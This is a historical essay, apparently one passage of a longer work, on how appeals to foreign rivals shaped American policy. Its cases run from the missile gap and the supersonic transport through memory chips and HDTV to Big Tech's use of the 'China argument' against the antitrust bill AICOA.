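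The dissents did not reach everyone who relied on the numbers. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958 and saw only Air Force figures. As a precaution, they tested their conclusions against a smaller Soviet attack of 150 or 250 missiles. Kaplan points out that they could not have known that some agencies expected only 50.

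### What people wanted from the gap

The missile gap was frightening because most American nuclear weapons were on bombers at unprotected bases. If the Soviets had enough missiles to destroy those bases in a surprise attack, the United States might be unable to strike back. The Gaither Committee, which President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed to advise him on early warning and civil defense, warned of a period when this could happen in a secret report of November 1957. The report soon leaked, and one newspaper ran a story headlined "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

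The Air Force accepted the advice to spread its bombers over more bases and to keep some of them in the air at all times, which wore planes out sooner and strengthened the case for new ones. It resisted the advice to put bombers in underground shelters, which might have cost $10 billion or more. Officers objected to the price and doubted the shelters would work, but Kaplan thinks they mainly worried about losing money for offensive weapons.

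Companies also had a stake in the forecast. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. He had once been an assistant to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions. In the summer of 1958 Lanphier told Symington that the CIA's staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from their director, Allen Dulles. The two men took the charge to Dulles, who put the number of Soviet ICBM tests at six. An interagency committee found no others and suspected that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

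Lanphier then pointed out that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so if the Soviets had carried out only six, they could not be about to deploy 100 ICBMs. Either the test count or the forecast had to be wrong. Lanphier thought it was the test count, but over the following months Dulles and his staff slowly concluded that it was the forecast.

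The public debate also compared unlike figures. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that critics compared the intelligence agencies' projections of how many missiles the Soviets could deploy with the number the United States planned to deploy. At the end of 1957, the comparison was between a possible 500 Soviet missiles and 65 Atlases scheduled for 1961. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates announced that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets probably would do. This was a better basis for comparison, but the forecasts fell at the same time, so the change looked like a trick. Stoertz recalled Symington complaining that the administration had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget books.

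Newspaper columnists published even higher estimates. According to Military Wiki, Joseph Alsop cited "classified intelligence" in 1959 to claim that the Soviet Union would have as many as 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 for the United States. His Soviet figure was almost twice the 800 that the Air Force, a few months later, forecast for 1963.

Senator John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. In a speech quoted at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he blamed the loss of the missile race on the Eisenhower administration's "complacent miscalculations" and "penny-pinching budget cutbacks." He also argued that if the country had to err, it should err on the side of security. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

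Historians have argued about whether Kennedy knew that there was no missile gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960. But Dulles could not have told him that there was no gap, because the CIA did not believe that yet. A week later, its forecast for mid-1961 was 150 Soviet launchers, more than the planned US Atlas force. Kennedy and the officials who briefed him were wrong about the gap, but he also stated a disputed forecast as though it were certain.

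When charges of a missile gap spread in 1958, Eisenhower had an aide find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and he concluded from the answer that the new alarm was probably no better founded. He could not say much of this in public, because the U-2 flights were secret even from Congress. In a reversal of the Iraq case, the president withheld evidence that would have helped his own side, while alarming figures leaked from the Air Force.

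The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles was not so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. The bluff fooled professionals as well as the public. In June 1959, CIA analysts accepted the Soviet claim that mass production had begun.

Nearly everyone who invoked the gap wanted more spending rather than the removal of a rule, and they got some. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with starting or speeding up funding for about a dozen American strategic weapons programs at once.

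The dispute over a nuclear test ban concerned oversight, since a treaty would have limited what weapons laboratories could do. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. Opponents of a ban, among them the physicist Edward Teller, argued above all that the Soviets could test in secret underground and pull ahead. This race framing was about warhead design and cheating and did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. By the time the Senate debated a treaty in 1963, the missile gap had been discredited, and opponents pointed instead to very large bombs. The Soviets did lead in these, having exploded one in 1961 that was at least three times as powerful as any the United States had tested. Supporters answered that the country had little use for bombs of that size. The Senate approved the treaty, which banned all tests except underground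 ones, by 80 votes to 19.

### How the agencies found out

To disprove the gap, the agencies had to show that launch sites were absent from the Soviet Union, which was too large for spy planes to search. Eisenhower halted U-2 flights over the country for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because some officials hoped for an arms-control agreement. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites, including one at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and the flights ended permanently. Stoertz thought that this flight might have produced the first photographs of ICBM sites under construction, but that the U-2 could never have searched enough territory to determine the size of the program.

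The first successful photographic satellite in the Corona program flew in August 1960 and produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Its pictures were blurrier than the U-2's but covered vast areas. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site.

In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. American analysts had meanwhile learned that the Soviets were testing two new ICBMs. This suggested why the Soviets had built so few of the first model, which was enormous, needed elaborate support facilities and used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long.

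In June 1961 the agencies cut their main estimate to between 50 and 100 launchers, but they still could not tell whether they were finding so few because few existed. Photographs taken that summer resolved this by showing that sites in the field looked much like the ones at the test range, so analysts knew what to search for, and that many of the suspected areas contained no ICBM sites. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), finished that September, the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They estimated 10 to 25 launchers and concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a small number of the first model and wait for a better one. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. Four days after the agencies finished the estimate, Alsop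 reported the sharp reduction in his column.

As the Arms Control Association notes, the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. The American Atlas entered service in September 1959 and the first Soviet ICBM in January 1960. The Soviets chose a small first force for their own reasons, and apparently made that choice around the time alarm in Washington was greatest.

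The American buildup went ahead anyway. In March 1961, six months before the September estimate, Kennedy asked Congress for more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for double the production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. The new intelligence gave officials a firmer basis for deciding how much was enough. In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, called the gap a "myth" that "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" had created, and said he did not want to give such people grounds for another one. Kennedy joked that he had helped spread the myth himself. By 1967 the United States had 41 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each and 1,000 Minutemen, compared with the several thousand ICBMs the Air Force had once hoped to build.

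## What industries asked for in the name of European and Japanese competition

Between about 1970 and 1992, several American industries pointed to European and Japanese competitors when they asked the government for help. Unlike the number of Soviet missiles, which nobody in Washington could count before 1961, the evidence about these competitors was mostly public. Anyone could watch Concorde fly or buy a Japanese memory chip. People still disagreed about how strong the competitors were, because many of the warnings were about what they would be selling ten or twenty years later.

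### The supersonic airliner

Britain and France announced in November 1962 that they would jointly build Concorde, an airliner designed to fly at about twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency, had been lobbying for an American supersonic transport (SST) since 1961. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes how Concorde became his main theme. Halaby warned President Kennedy that a successful Concorde would end American leadership in civil aviation, eliminate more than 50,000 jobs and perhaps leave a future president flying in a foreign aircraft. Pan American, the leading American international airline, told officials that it was about to order six Concordes, although it preferred a larger and faster American plane. Kennedy announced the American program on 5 June 1963, the day after Pan American made its order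 public.

Officials who wanted an American SST rated Concorde more highly than did officials who doubted the American project. The FAA told a cabinet-level committee in 1965 that Concorde was on schedule and that its systems had no problems. The director of the CIA told the same committee to be very skeptical of British and French forecasts, and in December 1966 the committee estimated that Concorde would cost 15 percent more to operate than the American plane. This skepticism came partly from engineering evidence and partly from a low opinion of European industry. The president of the airline TWA said that Concorde had poor economics but "will fly, it will fly well", which was closer to the truth than either camp's view.

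By March 1971 the government had committed $864 million to the supersonic transport (SST) program, and Magruder (1971), the official in charge, was asking the House for more. He forecast that without an American SST, the country would import 200 Concordes worth $7.0 billion and lose $10.1 billion in foreign sales, a trade loss of $17.1 billion between 1978 and 1990. He said an improved Concorde would raise the loss to $22.1 billion, airlines buying their other planes from the same European suppliers would raise it to $27.1 billion, and deals to share production with foreign factories would bring it to almost $30 billion. Inflation and spare parts brought his total to more than $50 billion. All these figures depended on Concorde being profitable for airlines, and he conceded that they "only convey possibilities of what could happen".

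Magruder mainly wanted money, but he also argued against banning supersonic planes from major airports. Some critics wanted a ban because of the noise, and he called any such ban hasty for an aircraft still eight years from commercial use.

Both houses of Congress voted against further funding that month. The House reversed itself in May. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon urged the Senate to follow for the sake of jobs and technological leadership, but the Senate refused. Horwitch thinks this may have been the first time that appeals to prestige and foreign rivalry failed to save a government demonstration program. Such appeals had kept the supersonic transport program going through most of the 1960s.

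The cancellation left Concorde without an American competitor, which makes Magruder's forecast easy to check. The United States imported none of the 200. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. Pan American had cancelled its options by early February 1973, eight months before that year's oil crisis, according to a newspaper clipping that Annenberg (1973), the American ambassador in London, sent to Nixon. Magruder had also said that the Soviet Tu-144 could be in airline service by 1972 or 1973. It began carrying passengers in November 1977, and the Soviets grounded it after a fatal fire less than a year later, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*.

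One of his minor warnings proved much more accurate. He listed the A300, a subsonic twin-engine European airliner, among the planes that might draw airlines away from American suppliers. Its maker, Airbus, overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2003. An American SST would probably have done little to prevent this, since Airbus won its customers with subsonic jets.

### Rules for recombinant DNA

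In the 1970s biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) set safety rules for the laboratories it funded. In 1977 Congress considered going further. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have set up a federal commission to license laboratories, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the idea.

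Opponents warned that strict rules would send the research to other countries, but they seem to have relied more on the argument that the work was safe. Sullivan reports in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the scientists who first raised the alarm had come to believe, based on new findings, that the work could be done safely, and were lobbying against the strictest provisions. Researchers also worried that states and cities would add harsher limits.

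Harvard wanted a national law that would preempt local ones. Chira's *Playing to Win* describes how the university hired a registered lobbyist and drafted its own federal bill. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, it stopped supporting a House bill after an amendment softened the language on federal standards.

Congress passed none of the bills. The NIH rules stayed in force, and the agency relaxed them as it came to understand the risks better, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. American companies went on to lead the new biotechnology industry. Their success doesn't refute the warning that a law would drive research abroad, because there was no law to test it.

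The claim that rules would hand the work to foreigners depended on foreign laboratories being freer than American ones. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that West Germany adopted guidelines similar to the American ones between 1975 and 1978, and that Britain had comparable rules. The West German research minister then tried to pass a law, but the country's research organizations defeated it in 1980. A strict American statute might still have put American laboratories at a disadvantage, but only to the extent that it was stricter than the foreign rules.

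### Memory chips

American chip makers warned from the late 1970s that Japanese companies were taking over the market for memory chips, and by the mid-1980s Japanese companies did outsell them worldwide. *The Scope of the High-Definition Television Market and Its Implications for Competitiveness* (Webre, 1989), a Congressional Budget Office paper, reports that all but three American manufacturers stopped making dynamic random access memories, the standard memory chips in personal computers, during the 1980s. Sales of personal computers were growing fast at the time.

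The American chip industry asked for and got protection from chips sold below cost and help with research. Japan signed a trade agreement in 1986 that set minimum prices and promised foreign companies more access to the Japanese market. In 1987 the U.S. government and 14 American companies set up SEMATECH, a research consortium for chip manufacturing, and split the cost equally. The armed forces' dependence on foreign chips was one reason for creating it, but the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described the consortium's purposes as "chiefly commercial" and expected it to help the military mainly by strengthening the industry.

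This warning was more reliable than the forecasts about Concorde because it relied on past sales, not on guesses about what the Japanese government intended or whether a plan would work. Trade statistics, company accounts and American computer makers' purchases of the chips all showed the shift. The people raising the alarm stood to gain from protection, but anyone could check their numbers.

The conclusions people drew from those numbers were less well supported. Webre blames most of the American industry's troubles between 1984 and 1986 on a fall in demand, not on Japanese gains. American computer companies also did very well using Japanese and Korean memory chips. In July 1993, the abstract of a talk titled *SEMATECH* (1993) described the American chip industry as second to Japan's after a decade of losing market share. American companies regained the largest share of the world market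 that year.

SEMATECH's part in this recovery is disputed. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) called its record "a warning rather than a blueprint" for other industries. Webre (1990), in *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, credited it with getting chip makers and their equipment suppliers to tell each other what they needed, which had already led some suppliers to spend their research money better. But he noted that SEMATECH was developing manufacturing technology for use five to eight years later. Most of that technology would have arrived too late to explain a recovery in 1993.

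The recovery also came mainly from products other than memory. American companies had long been better at designing chips than at making them cheaply, and Intel owned the designs of the processors in most personal computers, which Japanese companies could not copy by getting better at making memory. American companies never regained their old position in memory, and South Korean companies took the lead from Japan during the 1990s. The trade agreement and SEMATECH may have kept some American memory and equipment makers in business, but they cannot explain most of the recovery.

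### The Fifth Generation project and antitrust relief

Japan's success with memory chips added to the alarm when its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project in 1982 to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could use the project to take the lead in computing. They asked for a national center for research on such systems. Feigenbaum was a leading expert in the field and had co-founded two companies in it.

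The project ended in the early 1990s with working prototypes but no important commercial product. Ordinary microprocessors, many of them American, had improved faster than its specialized machines. The American government's response, which included a large military AI research program, had little to do with this failure. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had based their forecast on a published plan and on Japan's record in other products, but neither the plan nor the record was evidence that anyone knew how to build the machines.

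American companies wanted relief from antitrust law. A group of computer and chip makers set up a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in 1982. They feared that competitors or customers would sue them for colluding. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. For ventures that notified the government, it also limited damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. This was a small change, since companies could still lose a lawsuit.

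The industry's antitrust problem may have been small too, because the joint research company was already two years old when the Act passed. In 1990, when some policymakers wanted to extend the Act to joint manufacturing, Webre found that antitrust law was no barrier to most common types of joint production. Surveys covering the previous 15 years had found that companies announced almost one joint production venture a week. The surveys left out ventures that companies never tried for fear of a lawsuit, and Webre accepted that a looser law might produce more joint ventures. He thought the adversarial habits of American business were a more likely obstacle.

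He also warned that an industry-wide manufacturing venture could raise prices at home if the government restricted imports as well. Foreign competition was supposed to stop such a venture from raising prices, but the same industries often asked for protection from foreign competitors. Congress extended the Act to joint manufacturing in 1993.

### High-definition television

High-definition television (HDTV) offered roughly twice as many lines on the screen as existing sets, and Japan had a head start. *HDTV, Telecommunications, and Competitiveness* (Ferguson, 1989), a confidential memo on what HDTV policy meant for the computer maker DEC, lists trade associations and the Pentagon's research agency among the groups that had proposals for HDTV. Some of these groups hoped to use it to rebuild American consumer electronics and support chip makers. The American Electronics Association asked the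 government for $1 billion in loans and loan guarantees, $300 million for research and $50 million to develop standards.

The AEA forecast that Americans would buy 11 million HDTV sets a year by 2010. It warned that if American companies supplied less than half of that market, they would also lose ground in computers and semiconductors, because their rivals would gain experience and lower their costs by making parts for televisions. In the worst case, it predicted, American chip makers would lose half their share of the world market. The AEA based these predicted losses on the opinions of a panel of industry executives and engineers.

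Webre checked this chain of reasoning for the CBO with the AEA's own numbers. HDTV sets would use $1.8 billion worth of chips in 2010, about 0.6 percent of a $303 billion world market. Webre calculated that even if every company bought chips only from its own country, American chip sales would be $272 million higher if American companies supplied 50 percent of the American HDTV market rather than 10 percent. In the AEA's forecast, the same difference in market share decided whether American companies sold $62 billion or $124 billion worth of chips, a gap more than 200 times as large.

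Webre found that the chips in an HDTV set would be no more advanced than those already in production, and that the American chip industry spent over $2 billion a year on research. He was answering an argument the AEA could make, that HDTV would matter beyond its sales because it would push companies to develop better chips. He allowed that HDTV might affect one specialized type, the chips that process digital signals. Reischauer (1989), the CBO's director, told the Senate that advocates had made strong claims without strong evidence, and that Congress should demand convincing evidence from any industry that wanted preferential treatment. A trade group and congressmen who favored more funding immediately criticized the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Downplays the Importance of HDTV to Industry*.

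The AEA did not get its package. American companies and laboratories developed a digital system that became the basis of the national standard in 1996. Japan had begun broadcasting with an older analog system, which it later abandoned. As the CBO had suspected, the sets took longer to catch on than most forecasters expected, but by 2010 Americans were buying far more than 11 million a year. The AEA had underestimated the size of the market and was badly wrong about the consequences, since American companies supplied well under half of the sets and still had close to half of the world's chip sales.

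### AT&T and the case against national champions

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system and made its equipment, for monopolizing the industry. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the department to drop the case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's single national network. His objection concerned wartime communications, not a rival's progress, so it was not really a race framing, but he was asking for the treatment a national champion gets. The department refused. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The settlement required those companies to keep a single point of contact for national security, which met at least part of the military's concern without keeping the monopoly.

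The law professor Tim Wu later cited the AT&T breakup to rebut technology companies that invoked China to oppose antitrust action. In The New York Times' *Don’t Fall for Facebook’s ‘China Argument’* (2018), he compares how the United States and Japan treated their leading companies. Just when Japan seemed about to overtake the United States, American officials put IBM through 13 years of antitrust investigation and trial and split AT&T into eight companies. Wu argues that new companies could then grow without fear of being crushed, which produced independent software makers, personal computers and online services. Japan promoted the mainframes of its champion NEC, kept its telephone monopoly NTT intact, and largely missed all three. In an interview, BRINK News' *Tech Monopolies Are Stifling Innovation. Antitrust Enforcement May Help* (2018), he added that the American telephone industry had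 been stagnating by the 1960s.

The mechanism is plausible, but some of the dates fit poorly. Microsoft and Apple were founded in the 1970s, and CompuServe, which Wu lists among the companies that rushed into online networking after the breakup, opened its consumer service in 1979. Federal regulators had already made AT&T let customers attach other companies' equipment to its lines, so earlier, milder oversight deserves some of the credit. The government dropped the IBM case in 1982 without winning anything. If the case helped software companies, it did so by making IBM more careful while it lasted, an effect that is hard to measure.

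The two countries differed in many other ways. The United States had more venture capital, larger research universities and a military that paid for the early internet, and Japan suffered a financial collapse at the start of the 1990s. Japan also opened its telephone market to competitors and began to privatize NTT in 1985, so it did not simply protect its monopoly. With only two countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of antitrust policy from these other factors.

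The verdict also depends on the date and the product. NEC was the world's largest chip maker in the late 1980s, and someone making Wu's comparison then could have concluded that national champions worked. The American record looks less impressive in telephone equipment. AT&T's equipment business became a separate company, Lucent, which merged with a French competitor in 2006 and now belongs to Nokia of Finland. The breakup may not have caused this, but a fair comparison should include it along with the successes.

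Wu's example shows that antitrust action against a leading company doesn't always hand the market to foreign rivals, since the United States kept its lead in computing after the 1980s. To show that breaking up AT&T served American technology better than protecting it would have, Wu would need to know what an intact AT&T would have done, or to compare many more countries and industries.

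## What technology companies asked for in platform, payments and 5G policy

By 2018 China had replaced Japan as the rival that American technology companies named when they wanted lighter rules. The chip makers of the 1980s had mostly asked for money and protection from imports. Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple needed neither, and mainly wanted Congress not to regulate them.

### Facebook's warnings

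In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had worked with Donald Trump's campaign and had harvested data from 87 million users. Asked about new laws, he accepted special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said that American companies must still be able to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*. A press photographer captured his notes, which included a blunter reply to any proposal to break up Facebook: "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies."

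Consent rules had little to do with China's lead in face recognition. As Quartz pointed out, China had three billion-dollar companies that worked only on face recognition and the United States had none, largely because the Chinese government backed these companies and used the technology for surveillance. Congress never passed a consent law, but Illinois already had one, and such laws can cost companies money. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois law before shutting down its own face recognition system in 2021.

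The AI Now Institute quotes Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's second-in-command, as saying in 2019 that people worried about the power of American technology companies, but also about the power of Chinese ones, which they realized "are not going to be broken up".

In July 2020 the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified before the House antitrust subcommittee. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg said that China was building its own version of the internet and exporting it, and that almost half of the top technology companies were Chinese, while ten years earlier the vast majority had been American. He didn't say how he ranked them. Tencent was the only Chinese company among the ten largest technology companies by stock-market value at the end of 2025.

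His broader warning, that Chinese internet companies would become serious competitors, came true. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 170 million American users by 2024. But it gained them while Congress was leaving Facebook alone, so oversight of American platforms can't have been the cause. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Facebook's parent company, Meta, was not a monopoly, partly because it had to compete with TikTok.

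### What the bill would have required

In October 2020 the subcommittee's Democratic staff recommended breaking up or restricting the largest platforms. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a package of bills, including the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which could have forced companies to sell parts of their business. The milder American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) came closest to passing.

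AICOA applied to very large platforms. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), the 2022 version covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users or 100,000 business users, and annual US sales or a market value above $550 billion. ProPublica's *S.2992* says the bill prohibited such a platform from favoring its own products, unfairly limiting competing ones, or enforcing its terms of service in a discriminatory way. Amazon, for example, could have violated the bill by ranking its own batteries above a better offer from another seller. The bill also prohibited platforms from using a seller's private sales data to compete with that seller, and from restricting interoperability, the ability of outside products to connect to the platform.

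*The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S. 2992)* (Sykes, 2022), an analysis for Congress, explains that companies could have defended their conduct on grounds of user privacy, data security or the functioning of the platform. For some of the listed practices, a company could also have avoided liability by showing that it had not harmed competition. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have enforced the law. The law would not have broken up any company, although opponents often discussed the whole package as if it would.

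### The security argument

In September 2021 twelve former national-security officials wrote to the leaders of the House. They included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) reports that they asked Congress to delay the House antitrust bills until it had studied their security implications. They argued that China creates and supports national champions, and that restricting only American giants would clear the way for companies such as Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba.

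Project DISCO's *Former Intel, Defense Officials* quotes the officials' warning that the bills would reduce research, let foreign companies displace American ones at home and abroad, and possibly give Beijing sensitive data and intellectual property.

The evidence for the first claim was mostly how much the companies spend on research. After the bill died, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, returned to this argument in *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025). The paper puts the research spending of the five largest American technology companies at over $150 billion a year, more than that of any country except the United States and China. Much of that research is useful to the armed forces, but the figure doesn't show how much less the companies would spend if Amazon had to rank products fairly. AICOA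 would have left them with nearly all of their revenue, and a company facing more competition might spend more on research or less.

The second claim depends on where American and Chinese companies compete. Few American users were likely to switch to Tencent or Baidu, and a rule about how Amazon treats sellers in the United States would have left it largely free to compete as before in India or Brazil. The claim fits the House's merger bill better. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, objected in a 2021 paper that the bill would severely restrict acquisitions by American companies but not by their foreign rivals.

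The third and most specific claim was that if platforms had to connect with outside businesses, some of those businesses could be Chinese. The Senate committee partly addressed this by excluding companies controlled by the Chinese government from the bill's protection. The bill still protected private Chinese companies, whose independence from the state is often doubtful, and a platform that refused to connect with them might have had to defend that decision in court.

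After Russia invaded Ukraine, the rival in these letters changed. In April 2022 another group of former officials asked the congressional committees on defense and intelligence to review the bills, in an open letter carried by TechNet's *Former Cabinet Secretaries, CIA Directors, Military Leaders and Other National Security Officials*. They argued that the platforms' size helped them fight Russian disinformation and cyberattacks. Their argument was about what large companies can do for the government in a crisis, and it would have applied even without a technology race.

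A 2019 Carnegie Endowment essay suggested a compromise in which courts and agencies would punish illegal conduct but tailor the remedies, especially breakups, to protect national security, and Congress would hear from security experts before deciding.

### Who paid for the argument

According to a Politico analysis, all twelve signatories of the September 2021 letter had ties to large technology companies, either directly or through organizations those companies funded. Greenwald reprints the details in *Former Intelligence Officials, Citing Russia, Say Big Tech Monopoly Power is Vital*, a hostile commentary. Seven signatories had roles at Beacon Global Strategies, a public relations firm that reportedly had Google as a client. Frances Townsend, a former White House adviser, sat on an advisory board of the American Edge Project.

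Facebook created the American Edge Project, which presented itself as a coalition. But tax records showed that its only founding money was a $4 million donation from Facebook between December 2019 and October 2020, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Reporting Live From This Glass House*. Facebook called this a seed grant and said that many others had since contributed. Facebook remained the main donor and gave $34 million in all, according to Mammoth Times' *Facebook was the main donor to a group that fought antitrust reforms* (2023). Common Dreams' *Move Over Weapons Makers Facebooks Wants Its War Profits Too* (2022) reports that the group had by then spent nearly $1.5 million on online ads that warned about China and blamed antitrust rules for weakening national security. The group has since run similar campaigns about AI.

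In 2022 former Trump national security adviser Robert O'Brien, former director of national intelligence John Ratcliffe and a colleague wrote to congressional leaders. They said they knew "with certainty" that China would welcome any action that weakened the American technology industry. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, found tax disclosures showing that CCIA had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. The letter didn't mention this, and CCIA cited O'Brien as if he were a neutral expert.

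The letters offered little evidence that a legislator could check and relied on the signatories' experience. Readers largely had to take the signatories' word, so it matters more than usual who was paying them.

### The case that breaking up the platforms would help

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Sitaraman (2020) made the most detailed case in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*. He began by disputing the idea that the companies were competing with China on America's behalf. Apple made its phones in China, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, Google had opened an AI center in Beijing, and Facebook had repeatedly tried to enter the country. He argued that American companies that work with Chinese companies probably strengthen China's military, because Chinese companies have to share technology with it.

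Sitaraman then argued that a few large companies give Beijing more leverage than many small ones. Beijing can pressure a large company that depends on Chinese customers or factories, and that company may lobby Washington for what China wants. Among many smaller companies, some will buy elsewhere or stay out of China. He considered the opposite possibility, that monopoly profits make a company independent while small companies with thin margins need every market they can get, but rejected it because the large companies were eager to expand in China. His reasoning is fair for Apple, although AICOA would not have moved any iPhone factories out of China. It is weaker for Google and Facebook, whose main services China blocked.

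Sitaraman's third argument was that protected companies become slow to innovate and sometimes suppress inventions that threaten their business, as AT&T did in the 1930s with recording devices that could have led to answering machines. Weapons makers are another cautionary example, since the Government Accountability Office found that 67 percent of 183 major weapons contracts had been awarded without competition. Sitaraman answered the objection that AI and quantum computing need giant budgets by saying that Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram and WhatsApp, and that the government should pay for more research itself. The second answer makes his case depend on new research funding, and Congress could easily pass the breakup without it.

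In October 2021 the American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and four other advocacy groups replied to the twelve officials. They wrote that TikTok would not exist if Facebook hadn't killed Vine, an American app for short videos. This overstates Facebook's role. Facebook did cut off Vine's access to its users' friend lists in 2013, but Twitter owned Vine, neglected it and shut it down. The groups argued more convincingly that relying on a few companies concentrates risk, because a spy or hacker then has fewer targets to break into.

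Some conservatives agreed with them. In the Heritage Foundation paper *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, Ellis and Frederick (2022) called the companies' security arguments self-serving and noted that lawmakers had written many of the reforms specifically to reduce security risks. In a July 2021 executive order, President Biden had similarly named competition as the right answer to foreign monopolies.

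### How the bill died and came back

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved AICOA despite the security letters, voting 16 to 6 in January 2022, four months after the first letter. Five Republicans joined the Democrats. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate and expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

Several things could explain the bill's failure. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, said he supported the bill but never scheduled a vote. Some Democrats worried that it would make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech, and the election was close. The companies also used many arguments. Fang reports that they stressed security and jobs to Republicans and told Democrats that more competition online would increase hate speech. Roll Call attributes the failure of the earlier versions to strong industry opposition in general. No published evidence separates the effect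 of the China argument from these other factors, and the argument may have made little difference.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a new version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in June 2026. ITIF's *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S.4746)* (2026), signed by more than 30 groups and individuals, is mostly about the harm the signatories attribute to a similar European law, the Digital Markets Act. It mentions foreign rivals only once, in a phrase near the end about "state-backed rivals abroad".

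The industry's newer arguments also fit poorly with its older ones. CCIA's *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026) says that AI companies founded since 2015 now attract most venture capital and that a five-year-old company has overtaken the leader in sales to businesses. If newcomers can do that, the country's technological lead depends less on the five companies that the former officials wanted to protect. The industry could answer that AI startups rent computing power from those companies and take investment from them, which is true of most of the large startups.

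### Whether China restrained its own companies

From late 2020 Chinese regulators acted against several of the country's largest technology companies, although the comparison with China assumed that Beijing would go on protecting them. In November 2020 they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before it was due to raise about $34 billion. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its site, which was similar to the conduct AICOA targeted. They also blocked Tencent's plan to merge two game-streaming companies, told platforms to allow links to one another, and fined the taxi app Didi $1.2 billion over its handling of data.

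All of this was well under way when the twelve officials wrote their letter, but Axios noted that they didn't mention it. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, made the same objection, according to the News Media Alliance's *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*.

Defenders of the American companies can fairly reply that Beijing later relaxed its campaign against Chinese platforms. Officials promised platforms more support from the spring of 2022. In July 2023 they fined Ant about $1 billion and announced that they had dealt with most of the sector's problems. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met technology executives, including Ma. But by late 2022 Alibaba had lost more than three-quarters of its peak market value, and although the pandemic and tension with Washington contributed, few people would call the campaign harmless. Beijing may have relaxed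 it because it was doing too much damage to China's leading technology companies.

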